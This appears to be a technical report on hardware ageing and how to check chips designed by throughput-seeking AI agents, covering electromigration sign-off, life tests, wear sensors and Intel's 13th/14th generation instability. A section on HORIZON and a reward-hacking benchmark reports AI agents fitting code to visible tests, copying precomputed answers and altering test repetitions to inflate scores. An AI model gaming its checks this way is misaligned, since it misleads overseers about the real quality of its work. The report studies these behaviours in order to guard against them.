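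Most processors slow down whenever they reach a fixed temperature, even if they have been cool for weeks. Lu and colleagues compared this rule with a lifetime budget on a simulated processor with a threshold of 110 °C. For programs hot enough to trigger the rule, the budget cut the average slowdown from 7% to 4% with the same expected lifetime. Servers gained more because they have long quiet periods. The simulated server's slowdown in the busy period fell from 16% to 6% when it was cool 60% of the time, and disappeared when it was cool 75% of the time.

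A chip gains the most speed from saved lifetime when it uses that lifetime evenly. Suppose wear per hour equals the square of speed. Using one unit of life in the first hour and three in the second gives an average speed of 1.37, while using two in each hour gives 1.41. The more steeply wear rises with speed, the more lifetime a short burst of extra speed uses. Lu and colleagues found that accepting a 10% shorter lifetime made their programs only about 1% faster.

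Liu and colleagues gave each of 36 simulated cores its own lifetime budget and assigned the heaviest task to the core with the most life left in its budget. After 40 rounds, the standard deviation of the balances was 2.27 rounds' worth of life. Assigning the heaviest task to the coolest core instead left a standard deviation of 41.08, with some cores far more worn than others. A core's temperature doesn't reflect how hard it worked in the past or its current density.

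Microsoft's system for overclocking servers also rations extra speed according to both wear and power. Stojkovic and colleagues report that it cut tail latency (the delay of the slowest responses) by 9%, application costs by 30% and energy use by 10%. Such systems manage hardware that has already been designed. *Machines that know they are aging* (2026), an overview of the field, notes that these systems balance active and idle components but don't connect the condition of the hardware to higher-level planning. It adds that joint design of hardware and software fixes the relationship between the two when the system is built.

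A wear manager can keep a badly chosen design from failing early, but the owner then loses some of the throughput that the design agent was scored on. Design D, for example, has a throughput of 130 and a life of two years. If its lifetime falls with the eighth power of its speed, roughly as in Microsoft's projections for air-cooled servers, the manager has to hold it to about 86% of full speed to make it last seven years. That reduces its throughput to 111, while design B achieves 110 without being slowed. If engineers scored both designs on the throughput they can sustain for seven years, D's lead would shrink from 18% to 1%.

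## Design checks and safety margins before manufacture

Before a commercial chip is manufactured, it has to pass sign-off, which normally includes checks for wear. This is the strongest argument against the worry that a throughput-seeking agent will ship fragile hardware. The checks run on the finished layout, in which every wire has a width and a current, and the limits are the same however fast the design is. An agent that faces only a penalty in its reward can accept a violation if the extra speed outweighs the penalty, but extra speed can't offset a violation at sign-off.

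Engineers developed these checks for chips designed by people, and none of the studies below applies all of them to designs from an agent that optimizes for throughput. The evidence shows what the checks catch and where they can fail. Separate studies of coding agents show what happens when an agent can see its tests.

### From a lifetime target to a current limit

Sapatnekar (2026), in *Toward Accurate, Large-scale Electromigration Analysis and Optimization in Integrated Systems*, describes how engineers turn a target for the whole chip into a limit for each wire. They first divide the chip's permitted failure rate among its wires. Electromigration lifetimes roughly follow a lognormal distribution, so the chance $F$ that a wire fails within the service life $t_f$ is

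$$F = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\ln t_f - \ln t_{50}}{\sigma},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$, $t_{50}$ is the time by which half of such wires have failed, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the logarithms of their lifetimes.

If the service life is ten years, each wire is allowed a 0.01% chance of failing in that time, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $z$ is −3.72 and $t_{50}$ must be at least $10 \times e^{0.5 \times 3.72}$, or about 64 years. Black's equation gives the current density that produces this $t_{50}$ at the sign-off temperature, which becomes the limit. A typical wire at the limit would last more than six times the service life.

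The software then compares the current in each wire with that wire's limit. Short wires get a higher limit because the displaced atoms build up a back-pressure that can stop the movement before a void forms. *Electromigration verification strategies* (Siemes, 2026) lists three current checks used at the chipmaker Infineon. The peak current must not melt the wire. The root-mean-square current, which determines heating, must not warm the wire by more than 5 °C. The average current must stay low enough for the wire to reach its required lifetime.

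The assumed temperature adds a further margin. *Electromigration-Aware Architecture for Modern Microprocessors* (Gabbay and Mendelson, 2020) reports that design teams usually assume a worst case of 105 or 125 °C. Data-centre chips have to last at least ten years at 105 to 110 °C, and car chips 10 to 15 years at about 125 °C. With an activation energy of 0.9 eV, a wire at 85 °C wears nearly five times more slowly than one at 105 °C, so a chip that passes at 105 °C and runs at 85 °C has a large margin of wire life.

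Engineers also check the voltage that reaches each transistor. If 20 amps flow through a power grid with a resistance of 2 milliohms, the supply falls from 0.90 to 0.86 volts, and the transistors at the far end switch more slowly. The tools calculate this drop across the chip and flag any point where it exceeds a set share of the supply, such as 10%. Sapatnekar shows that, in the steady state, the mechanical stress electromigration builds up between two points of a wire is proportional to the voltage drop between them. Widening a wire to reduce the drop therefore also helps protect it from electromigration.

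### Timing with aged transistors

Timing software adds up the delays along each signal path and compares the total with the clock period. To check whether a design will still meet its timing as it ages, engineers have to give the software the delays of worn gates. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes how to calculate them. A physical model estimates the shift in threshold voltage for transistors that are under stress from 0% to 100% of the time, in steps of 1%. A circuit simulator then calculates each gate's delay with the worn transistors, for a range of input signals and loads. The results form an aged cell library, which standard timing tools can read.

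Building such a library for 1,000 gates, each measured with seven input slopes and seven loads, takes 49,000 simulations for one level of stress and almost 5 million for all 101 levels. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Circuit Aging Becoming A Critical Consideration*, an industry engineer says that most customers instead apply a flat margin, or "tax", to every transistor. A Synopsys manager says in the same publication's *How Big A Deal Is Aging?* that such margins can reach 5% to 10%.

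A flat margin is simple, but it makes the same allowance for lightly and heavily used paths. Suppose the clock period is 500 picoseconds and the margin is 8%. A path that takes 460 picoseconds when new will pass the check, because adding 8% gives 497. If its transistors are under almost constant stress and slow by 12%, the path will take 515 picoseconds, which is longer than the clock period. If they slow by only 2%, most of the margin is wasted. An agent scored with the flat margin has no reason to prefer the lightly used path.

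Babu and colleagues think flat margins are no longer sufficient, given the demand for speed and energy efficiency. Newer methods tailor the margin to the chip. *DAAS* (2025) estimates ageing from simulations of a single transistor at different voltages and temperatures, so designers can leave less margin. *Mission profile driven transistor aging modeling and simulation* (2025) uses temperatures that vary as they would in use instead of the usual fixed worst case. Both can recover speed that flat margins waste, but they leave less room for errors in the ageing model, and a strong optimiser is likely to use up whatever margin remains.

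### What sign-off does to an overdriven design

If an agent overdrives some wires, sign-off checks flag them and engineers must repair the layout. Gabbay and Mendelson describe this as a tedious process with many rounds of fixes. Engineers widen the wires, and sometimes they have to lower the clock frequency or limit the workload. Kahng, Nath and Rosing write that traditional design flows meet a ten-year lifetime requirement by overdesigning and sacrificing performance. For a commercial team with sound checks, a throughput-only score is therefore likely to lead to wasted effort and a chip slower than the one the agent designed.

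The imaginary accelerator whose wires failed in the fourth year passed the check because its manufacturer had assumed the chip would run cooler than it did. At the buyer's actual operating temperature, the current limits would have been lower and the fast design would have failed. The remaining danger is in cases like this, where the check runs correctly but its assumptions don't fit the design or its use.

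### Ten thousand wires at the limit

One such assumption is that few parts of the chip operate at their limit. If any single failure stops the chip, and failures are independent, the chip fails with probability

$$F_{\text{chip}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-F_i),$$

where $F_i$ is the failure probability of wire $i$ and $N$ is the number of wires. Reliability engineers call this the weakest-link model. Suppose each wire at its limit has a 0.01% chance of failing within the service life. With 100 such wires, the chip has about a 1% chance of failing. With 1,000 it has a 9.5% chance, and with 10,000 a 63% chance. All three chips pass a check that looks at one wire at a time.

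A limit can be adequate for a layout where a hundred wires come close to it, but much too loose when an optimiser has narrowed ten thousand wires until they reach it. The agent that removed 47% of the metal from its power networks was rewarded for this kind of narrowing.

Engineers can set the current limit based on the failure risk of the whole chip. Jerke and Kahng (2014), in *Mission Profile Aware IC Design*, tie the permitted failure probability to one divided by the number of wire segments, and warn that limits made for chips with millions of wires aren't safe for chips with billions. The probability has to be well below that fraction, because if each of 10,000 wires has a one-in-10,000 (0.01%) chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is still 63%. To reduce that risk to 1%, each wire may have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. With the same $\sigma$ of 0.5, $t_{50}$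 must rise from 64 to 108 years, and by Black's equation with $n = 2$ the current limit must fall by 23%. This lower limit requires a modest sacrifice of speed or area, but greatly reduces the risk of failure.

Engineers can't measure a one-in-a-million failure probability directly. Jerke and Kahng note that manufacturers can test only a few hundred wire structures efficiently, then scale the result up to millions or billions. The tests last hours at high current and temperature, but the product has to last years. Engineers add a correction for low confidence, but their estimates for very rare failures are still extrapolations.

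The weakest-link model can also be too pessimistic. Wires on one chip share its temperature and manufacturing flaws, so failures tend to cluster on the same chips and fewer chips fail in total. Sapatnekar adds that current in clock networks and power grids can often bypass a broken wire, although each break puts more current through the remaining wires. An agent that trims a power grid to save area may remove these alternative routes, so that the weakest-link model fits the grid better.

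Timing has the same problem. *Uncertainty aware circuit optimization* explains that a well-tuned circuit has many paths that only just meet the clock, which designers call a wall. The wall may be the best design if the predicted delays are perfect, but the more paths it contains, the more the speed of the finished chip varies. If each path independently has a 0.13% chance of being late, the chance that at least one is late is 12% with 100 such paths and 73% with 1,000.

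Ebrahimi, Oboril and colleagues point out that a circuit balanced when new becomes unbalanced in use, because its paths age at different rates depending on the workload. They design the circuit so that all paths use up their timing margin at the same time. This extends the life of a circuit with a given margin, but the ageing forecast has to be good because the paths all reach their timing limits together at the end of the chip's life.

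### Budgeting the total risk

Statistical electromigration budgeting checks the total risk of failure as well as the risk in each wire. ANSYS (2017), a simulation software company, describes the method in slides from a user meeting. The software converts the ratio of each wire's current to its limit into a failure rate, then adds up the rates for the whole product. The design passes if the total is within the budget.

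The table applies the weakest-link model to three hypothetical layouts, each with 10,000 wires and a ten-year service life, using $\sigma = 0.5$ and $n = 2$. A wire at 70% of its limit has about a one-in-7-million chance of failing in that time, and a wire 20% above its limit has a 0.14% chance.

| Layout | Wires at 70% of the limit | Wires at the limit | Wires 20% above the limit | Check of single wires | Chance of chip failure |
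|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 9,900 | 100 | 0 | Pass | 1.1% |
| Squeezed | 0 | 10,000 | 0 | Pass | 63% |
| Five violations | 9,995 | 0 | 5 | Fail | 0.8% |

The layout that fails the check of single wires is the safest of the three. With a budget of 2%, it and the cautious layout would pass, and the squeezed one would fail. According to *Product Documentation*, a guide to tools from the software company Cadence, engineers then have to fix only the violations that add significant risk, which shortens verification and improves performance.

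Budgeting catches the squeezed layout, but an agent that may place violations wherever they bring the most speed will tend to finish just inside the budget. The result then depends on the failure model, and the calculation is very sensitive to $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were 0.6 instead of 0.5 and the median lifetimes stayed the same, the cautious layout's risk would be about 17%. A team that lets an agent optimise against the budget therefore has more reason to hold part of it back.

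### When the mission profile is wrong

Every limit so far depends on a forecast of how customers will use the chip. Jerke and Kahng describe a mission profile as a list of operating states, such as sleep or high-speed operation, with the temperature of each and the time the product will spend in it. Engineers convert this profile into one effective temperature that would cause the same total damage to the wires, and derive the current limits from that.

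A chip might be checked for a ten-year life with 20% of the time at 105 °C and the rest at 65 °C. With an activation energy of 0.9 eV and constant current, this profile causes as much electromigration as 2.3 years at 105 °C. If a customer uses the chip to train AI models and keeps it at 105 °C for 80% of the time, it will accumulate the planned ten years of damage in less than three, even though the check was correct for the profile it used. Assuming a constant 105 °C would have covered this customer, but it would have made the chip slower or larger for everyone else.

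Jerke and Kahng tested two existing car chips against a profile with longer power-on times, which raised the effective temperature. The change hardly affected one design. In the other, some wires exceeded their limits, and the layout needed changes to pass. Only the profile had changed, so the case shows that a layout suitable for one use can fail the checks for another.

Finding the hardest realistic workload is difficult too. Sapatnekar says that finding the worst-case pattern of currents has been an open problem for many years. Engineers get very pessimistic results if they assume the worst temperature everywhere, but they may miss the most damaging program if they simulate typical ones.

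Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors are a real example of hardware stressed beyond its intended level. Hannaford, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, traces their instability to a clock circuit that is especially vulnerable to ageing at high voltage and temperature. Intel's *Link to Summary Article for Gen 13/14 K-SKU Desktop Processors* attributes the high voltage to microcode, the processor's built-in control software, which requested incorrect voltages. Neither account mentions a design agent. The case is relevant because a check made for one range of voltages gives no protection when software requests voltages outside it.

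### Relieving the most stressed wires

Designers can also change the architecture so that fewer wires come near their limit. Gabbay and Mendelson simulated a processor with three arithmetic units that always gave work to the lowest-numbered free unit. On most test programs, the first unit did over twice as much work as the second and nearly ten times as much as the third. At sign-off, designers have to assume the busiest unit's activity for all three. In the largest cache, the average line received 8% as many writes as the busiest line.

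Their remedy is to rotate the work. The processor starts from a different arithmetic unit each time and occasionally changes which physical registers and cache lines hold which data. In physical simulations at 105 °C, this reduced the heating currents in many signal wires by about 30% in the arithmetic units, 68% in the registers and 36% in the cache. The permitted lifetime rises with the inverse square of this current, so the parts last at least 2, 10 and 2.5 times as long, respectively. The study covers heating damage in signal wires but not in the power grid.

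Rotating the registers adds only 2.5% to their area and 50 picoseconds, about an eighth of a clock cycle, to their access time. Gabbay and Mendelson report negligible loss of performance. But an agent scored on throughput gains nothing from adding the rotation, and would remove it if the extra delay slowed the clock. Engineers who want such features have to require them or include their benefit in the score.

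### HORIZON and the tests an agent has seen

An agent that can run a check thousands of times and read the results is in effect optimising against that check, so a pass can be misleading. NVIDIA's HORIZON, the language-model system that edits hardware code, is an example. It reached a 100% pass rate, but after each attempt the agent could read the simulator's messages, the logs and the traces of failed tests, and the final result came from the same tests.

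Yu and colleagues warn that this can produce "over-solving", in which the agent fits its code to the failures it has seen rather than to the specification. A pass may then mean only that the design satisfies the visible tests. They did not measure how often this happened, so the 100% result does not show whether the designs are correct in general or whether the agent cheated. They also say that existing benchmarks for hardware-code agents generally cannot detect the problem.

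They propose splitting the tests into two levels. The agent gets detailed feedback while it repairs a design, but the final score comes from tests it has never seen. The unseen tests could include random inputs, an independent reference model, a mathematical proof that two circuits behave alike, or a differently configured simulator. SWE-bench, a software benchmark, already withholds its scoring tests until the agent has submitted its answer.

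Newer hardware benchmarks give credit for power, performance and area only after a design passes hidden checks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild a circuit after experimenting on its pins, works this way. According to the paper, Build-A-Chip-Bench does too, and also checks the layout. To check for wear, a team could hide several workloads and a slower lifetime model from the agent and use them only on finished candidates.

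### An independent score and a stopping rule

The reserved tool should use a different physical model from the agent's own tool, because two programs that both use Black's equation will share its errors. Sapatnekar gives an example with two connected wire segments that carry current in the same direction. Measurements show that the segment nearer the end where electrons enter breaks sooner, even if its current density is lower. Black's equation treats the segments separately and would predict that the wrong one breaks first. Models that follow the stress through connected wires predict this correctly, and recent versions run quickly, but they have not yet moved from research into practice.

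A team can use the independent score to decide when to stop optimizing. For example, if the agent's score is throughput, a separate tool can estimate the throughput each design can sustain for its full service life.

| Trials completed | Agent's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 108 | 107 |
| 400 | 114 | 111 |
| 600 | 118 | 109 |
| 800 | 121 | 104 |

The two scores diverge after 400 trials, so the team should return to the design from that point. A single drop in the independent score could be an estimation error, which is a reason to wait for a second drop before stopping. The agent must not have access to the independent score, or it will start to optimise that too. Choosing the best checkpoint also slightly favours lucky estimates, so the chosen design needs one more test that was not used to choose it.

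In HORIZON's records, the pass rate on tasks that involved writing test inputs rose from 47.8% to 100% over 32 iterations. The share of the design that those inputs exercised also rose, from 86.5% to 97.9%, even though the agent was not optimising it. This is mildly reassuring, although exercising a circuit doesn't prove that it works.

### Stress maps, changed conditions and locked settings

Engineers can check whether many components are just below their limits. A chart of each wire's current as a share of its limit would immediately distinguish the cautious and squeezed layouts in the table. The hundred most stressed wires, the paths with the least timing margin and the hottest blocks are worth inspecting closely. If the agent's design has far more components near their limits than an earlier chip that lasted well, the team has a reason to lower the limits before accepting the design.

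Analyzing designs under varied conditions exposes those that perform well only in the original test. Each final candidate could be analyzed at every combination of three voltages, three temperatures and ten workloads, including some workloads that the agent never used, which makes 90 analyses. A design whose lifetime falls sharply at a slightly higher voltage is a poor choice even if it passes at the planned voltage.

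Limiting the agent's choices can prevent some problems. The team can fix the supply voltage, maximum clock frequency and minimum power-wire width, and give the agent read-only access to the mission profile, current limits and checking scripts. Only people should be able to waive violations. *From Rebound to Remedy*, a study of agents that tamper with their tests, notes that restricting an agent's access to the tests is generally simpler than changing the model's internal workings.

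Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested such restrictions on software and data tasks. In the ordinary set-up, 13 language models exploited a weakness in the evaluation in 6.5% of runs. One model found a file of precomputed answers and copied it. Another reasoned that changing the number of test repetitions would raise its reported speedup without making the code much faster. Thaman then protected the scoring files, reduced the agents' access to other files, varied intermediate results and checked each step. The exploit rate fell to 0.8%, while the task success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

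The tasks did not involve chips, and the models are all from 2025 or earlier. Every model had a higher exploit rate on harder versions of the tasks, including two that had never exploited anything on the standard versions. Chip design is hard, so low exploit rates on easy tasks are weak evidence that rates would be low in chip design.

### What the checks cost

The main difficulty is how long evaluation takes. Yu and colleagues report that feedback on power, performance and area can take days or weeks, depending on the size of the design and how closely the evaluation matches sign-off. In a related project that improved logic-solving software, one full evaluation took about two hours on roughly 800 computers. An agent can't make thousands of attempts if each one takes that much time and computing power.

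Siemes writes that checking a whole large chip for electromigration at once takes too much time and memory. In one example, engineers check one of four identical converters in detail, then use a simplified model of it at the next level up. This makes the check feasible, but the simplified model has to represent the currents that flow when all the blocks work together.

Checking a sample of the agent's designs takes much less time than checking them all. At Chen and Han's 3.7 hours per layout, carrying 1,000 layouts through to final wiring would take 154 days, while doing this for every hundredth layout would take 37 hours. Wear analysis would add to that time, and testing under the 90 changed conditions is practical only for a few finalists.

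Language-model agents also cost money to run. HORIZON used about 210 million tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) to complete its benchmarks, although about 91% were repeated input, which the provider charges less for. Three of the twelve test categories accounted for 60% of the total. Thaman's test runs cost between $5 and $50 each, so repeating a reserved test 100 times would cost $500 to $5,000.

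## Detecting early wear in manufactured hardware

If a fragile design passes sign-off, the first evidence of the problem comes from finished chips. Before sale, engineers look for early wear by running sample chips in hot ovens. Later, they check sensors on the chips and the service records of large fleets. They developed these methods for chips that people designed, so the evidence about the methods shows how well they detect wear but not how often design agents cause it.

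### Why an agent can't learn from real lifetimes

The most accurate reward for durability would be how long each chip lasts, but that takes too long to measure. Suppose a company finishes a design every two years and needs each one to last seven. After 14 years it will have finished seven designs, but only three will have been in use for seven years. An agent may need thousands of scored designs, and by the time it had them, the factory process, the design tools and the agent would all have changed.

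The company builds very few of the designs that the agent considers. If the agent compares a thousand layouts and the factory makes one, nobody finds out how long the other 999 would have lasted. Bad results also arrive before good ones, because a design that wears out in two years is scored eight years before one that lasts ten. And when a chip fails, engineers can't tell from its age which of the agent's many choices caused the failure.

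Heating chips makes them wear out faster, but testing every design the agent proposes this way would still take too long. If the wear has an activation energy of 0.7 eV, reproducing seven years of use at 85 °C takes almost nine months at 125 °C, and the factory has to make the chips first. Engineers can use the results to check a few finished designs and to improve the predictor that scores later ones.

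### How an accelerated life test works

JEDEC, the semiconductor industry's standards body, publishes a baseline set of tests for new chips, currently *Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2025). The 2018 edition gives the following requirements for the central test, called high-temperature operating life.

Engineers take 77 chips from each of three production batches, 231 in all, so that the sample includes some normal manufacturing variation. The chips must come from the same factory and process as those for sale. They also go through the same preparation, including any burn-in, a short period of hot operation that weeds out defective chips.

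The engineers then run the chips for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, at 125 °C and the highest supply voltage that the datasheet permits, usually 5% to 10% above normal. They can't keep raising the heat and voltage to save time. The international standard for the procedure, IEC's *Semiconductor devices* (2025), defines maximum ratings for voltage and temperature, and exceeding them is likely to cause damage that might never occur in normal use.

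Finally, the chips cool and the engineers measure them. The IEC standard includes extra stress for chips that miss the measurement window, probably because some transistor ageing fades once the voltage is off, and a late measurement could make a worn chip look healthy. A chip fails if it no longer meets its specification, and JEDEC allows no failures among the 231.

Manufacturers expose other samples to moisture, high-temperature storage and rapid changes between hot and cold, according to Texas Instruments' *Reliability testing*. One of JEDEC's options for the last of these is to put 75 chips through 700 cycles between −55 °C and 125 °C. Manufacturers use a shorter test of up to 168 hours to find early failures, and it can need far more chips. To show with 60% confidence that no more than 100 in a million fail early, a manufacturer has to test 9,163 chips with no failures.

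Qualification requirements are lighter for some products. A new design in an already qualified family, with the same process and design rules and similar circuits, can qualify with one batch instead of three. For a unique and expensive chip, the manufacturer can use a sample one-third the usual size.

### What 231 surviving chips prove

To convert test hours into hours of use, engineers calculate how much faster the chips age in the oven. From the Arrhenius relationship, the acceleration factor is

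$$A_F = \exp\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right],$$

with both temperatures in kelvin. For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C (398 K) and use at 55 °C (328 K), this gives

$$A_F = \exp\left[\frac{0.7}{8.62\times10^{-5}}\left(\frac{1}{328}-\frac{1}{398}\right)\right] \approx 78.$$

The 1,000 hours therefore represent about 78,000 hours of use, or nearly nine years.

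The 231 chips together ran for 231,000 hours without a failure. Chen (2023), in *Statistical Interpretation of Life Test*, a presentation from NASA, gives the highest failure rate that is consistent with such a result:

$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{n\,t},$$

where $c$ is the confidence level, $n$ is the number of chips and $t$ is the length of the test. At 60% confidence, the limit is $0.916/231{,}000$ failures per hour, or 3,967 FIT in the oven. Dividing by 78 gives about 51 FIT at 55 °C.

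Confidence of 60% is fairly weak. If the true rate were exactly 51 FIT, all 231 chips would survive the test 40% of the time. At 90% confidence, the limit rises to 128 FIT. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* points out that small samples make the calculated rate artificially high, so a high limit does not mean that the chips are bad.

The limit also depends heavily on the activation energy and on how hot the chip runs in use.

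| Temperature in use | Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Use represented by 1,000 hours | Limit at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 °C | 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years | 51 FIT |
| 55 °C | 0.4 eV | 12 | 1.4 years | 330 FIT |
| 85 °C | 0.7 eV | 9.8 | 1.1 years | 410 FIT |
| 85 °C | 0.4 eV | 3.7 | 5 months | 1,080 FIT |

The servers Microsoft cooled with air reached 85 °C at normal speed. For a chip that runs that hot, six weeks in the oven equals little more than a year of use, unless the test also raises the voltage to speed up wear.

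### Why a chip can pass and still wear out early

A rate of 51 FIT corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 2,200 years, longer than any engineer expects a chip to last. The figure assumes a constant failure rate, which is roughly true in the flat middle of the bathtub curve. Chen notes that the limit also holds if the real rate is falling, but wear makes the rate rise. JEDEC's *Methods for Calculating Failure Rates in Units of FITs* (2021) therefore covers only failures that occur at a constant rate.

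Suppose an agent's design has a mean lifetime of five years at 85 °C, with lifetimes following a lognormal distribution with $\sigma = 0.5$, as in the earlier examples. About 60% of these chips fail within five years. But only 0.3% fail within the 1.1 years that the test represents at 0.7 eV, so there is about a 50% chance that all 231 chips survive. If the design belongs to a qualified family and the manufacturer tests only 77 chips, the design has about an 80% chance of passing.

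JEDEC warns that passing the 1,000-hour test does not necessarily demonstrate the required lifetime. Manufacturers need separate tests of electromigration, oxide breakdown, hot carriers, bias temperature instability and stress migration to show that. They usually run these tests on special wires and transistors when they introduce a new process, and use the results to set design rules such as the maximum current density. They do not have to repeat the tests for every new chip. Confidence in a new chip's durability therefore depends largely on measurements of other structures, and on sign-off correctly verifying that the chip stays within the rules.

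### Damage that the oven does not speed up

Heat speeds up some kinds of wear much more than others, and a few barely at all. Hot-carrier damage therefore has its own test, for which JEDEC specifies running 32 chips at their maximum frequency and a lower temperature. Manufacturers may skip this test if they have suitable data from test structures. Heat can even hide a problem, since storage tests above 180 °C can suppress stress migration by bringing the metal closer to its stress-free temperature.

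An unusual layout could fail in a way the standard test misses. Suppose an agent puts two busy blocks side by side, and they overheat only when both run at full power. If the test program runs them one after the other, the hot spot never forms. The oven ages the whole chip faster but doesn't reproduce the local heating that would damage it in use.

In its 2022 edition, JEDEC tells manufacturers to examine each product for new failure mechanisms and to determine how any they find respond to stress. That is harder when nobody fully understands the design. In Thompson's evolved circuit, some cells with no connection to the output still affected how well the circuit worked. An engineer planning a stress test from the circuit diagram would have ignored those cells.

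### Ageing sensors and timing monitors

Sensors on the chip can track wear after sale. A common one is the ring oscillator, an odd number of inverting gates joined in a loop so that a signal keeps circulating. As the transistors age, the loop slows. Engineers can compare a loop that runs constantly with a neighbour they switch on only for measurements. Temperature and voltage affect both loops, so the difference in their speeds shows the ageing.

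Such a sensor can give an early warning of bias temperature instability, because most of that damage comes early. For example, a signal path might need 470 picoseconds when new and have 500 available. If ageing adds 20 picoseconds of delay in the first year, and the added delay grows with time to the power 0.17, the sensor registers 13 picoseconds after a month. The path uses up its 30 spare picoseconds after about 11 years.

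However, the forecast is very sensitive to measurement error. If the true increase in the first year were 22 picoseconds instead of 20, the path would start to miss its timing after about six years. The power law also covers only this kind of ageing. A power wire, for example, may show little sign of trouble until a void has cut through most of it.

A ring oscillator measures wear only in its own transistors, but the most stressed part of the chip may be elsewhere. Timing monitors check the working paths directly. One type records a signal at the clock tick and again a moment later, and if the two values differ, the signal arrived late. By then an error has already occurred and the chip must correct it, unless engineers have added a small delay to the monitored copy so that it fails first. According to Babu and colleagues, a review by Juracy and co-workers identified timing-error monitoring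 and voltage adjustment as the most widely used methods for managing ageing in operation. But Li and colleagues consider Razor, a well-known timing monitor of this kind, impractical for demanding AI workloads.

A cheaper approach is to estimate wear from the conditions the chip has experienced. Srinivasan, Adve and colleagues proposed keeping a running total of estimated wear in *A Reliability Odometer*, based on RAMP and using the temperature sensors and activity counters that processors already had. A simpler version would use temperature alone and count an hour on a hot chip as several hours on a cool one. The total would help owners balance work between machines and help buyers price used processors. It can also quickly show that a customer runs the chip harder than the mission profile assumed. But it doesn't detect physical damage, so an error in the lifetime formula would make the total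 wrong.

Wear sensors take up area and don't increase throughput, so engineers have to require them instead of leaving the choice to the agent. Engineers should choose the sensors' locations from a stress map of the finished layout, since the agent may have put the heaviest current where no earlier design had it.

### Wrong answers without a crash

Owners can catch some of an ageing chip's errors by checking its arithmetic. Suppose an accelerator multiplies the weights (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the inputs (5, 6). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the weights first gives (4, 6), and multiplying these by the inputs also gives 56. If a worn circuit returned 47 instead of 39, the outputs would add up to 64, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

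Li and colleagues designed a version of this check for language-model accelerators that repeats a calculation only when the errors are large or frequent enough to matter. The check adds about 1.4% to the area of the arithmetic array and 1.8% to its power. When they inserted errors into language models, errors in the least significant bits had a negligible effect, but a few large errors in sensitive parts of a model severely degraded its answers. These are design experiments, so they show what such errors could do but not how often they occur in data-centre chips.

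Tolerating errors can also hide early wear. If a chip corrects or ignores its mistakes without recording them, its owner sees normal results until the errors become too frequent to handle. The service record should therefore include the number of failed checks, just as Microsoft's overclocked server logged its corrected cache errors. Li and colleagues used error tolerance to lower the supply voltage to about 0.7 volts, which saved 23% to 24% of the energy compared with earlier methods. An agent could use the same tolerance from the start to run the clock faster, which would leave less of it for errors caused by ageing.

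These errors matter most where many processors work on one job. Babu and colleagues note that a single uncorrectable memory error can affect thousands of graphics processors during AI training. After an outright failure, the operator at least knows which processor to replace, but a silent error may spread through the results before anyone notices.

### How soon fleet records show a problem

Companies that own many identical chips can compare failures across them. The table shows the expected number of wear failures among 10,000 chips for two designs with the same spread of lifetimes as before.

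| Time in service | Mean lifetime 10 years | Mean lifetime 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 15 |
| 2 years | 15 | 570 |
| 3 years | 150 | 2,200 |

Chips also fail at random. At 51 FIT, a fleet of this size has four or five random failures a year, so 15 wear failures would stand out. At 1,000 FIT, it would have about 88 random failures a year, and the 15 wear failures could easily pass unnoticed until the second year. An owner with 100 chips would probably see no wear failures in the first year and about six by the end of the second. By then, the manufacturer might have sold many more chips and started its next design.

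To learn why chips fail, engineers need to record each chip's age, temperature, voltage and workload as well as count the failures, and they have to open some of the failed chips to find the damage. They can't tell from an average lifetime alone, like the one for the Titan supercomputer's graphics processors, whether the cause was a poor design, a manufacturing fault or harsh conditions.

### Intel's 13th and 14th generation processors

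Intel's instability problem shows that diagnosis can be difficult even for a manufacturer that can examine returned chips. The vulnerable clock circuit Hannaford identified is the clock tree, which branches out to carry the clock signal through each core. Ageing shifted the signal's duty cycle, the share of each clock period for which it is on. Intel found that affected processors needed a significantly higher minimum voltage across several cores, and that periods of excessive voltage could add up. As a result, users experienced crashes and freezes.

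Hannaford lists four conditions that could cause the shift. Some motherboards delivered power beyond Intel's guidance. A control algorithm let the top i9 models stay in faster operating states even when hot. Microcode requested high voltages often and long enough to do damage. Microcode and motherboard firmware also requested raised voltages, especially when the processor was idle or lightly used.

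Intel released its fixes one at a time as the investigation continued.

| Date | Fix | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Default power settings | Keep motherboards within Intel's guidance |
| June 2024 | Microcode 0x125 | Correct the algorithm that allowed faster states at high temperature |
| August 2024 | Microcode 0x129 | Limit voltage requests above 1.55 volts |
| September 2024 | Microcode 0x12B | Include both earlier microcode fixes and reduce voltage requests at light load |
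| Later | Microcode 0x12F | Improve conditions for systems that run for days at light load |

Intel added the last update after a limited number of reports from such lightly loaded systems, and said it did not change the diagnosis. The updates reduce further stress but don't reverse ageing, and Intel told customers with persistent crashes to contact support or their supplier. It also extended the warranty by two years, to a maximum of five years from purchase (Hannaford, 2024, *Additional Warranty Updates on Intel Core 13th/14th Gen Desktop Processors*).

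Finding the cause of the ageing in Intel's Raptor Lake processors took more than half a year, according to heise online's *Defective Raptor Lake CPUs*. A separate manufacturing fault, oxidation in the connections between metal layers, made the search harder. It accounted for only a small number of the reports but produced similar symptoms, and Intel said there was no practical way to tell the two faults apart on a customer's machine. Intel had dealt with the oxidation in early 2023, so 13th generation processors had been in production for at least a year and a half before Intel announced the cause of the ageing in September 2024.

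A large manufacturer's checks can evidently miss stress that causes damage only in use. Intel doesn't specify in its accounts which qualification tests the processors passed, so the reason is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that an oven test holds the voltage at a chosen level, while in a customer's computer the microcode and motherboard keep changing it. Light loads also played a role, so testing only at full speed is risky. A throughput benchmark keeps the processor busy and would miss damage that builds up when it is idle.

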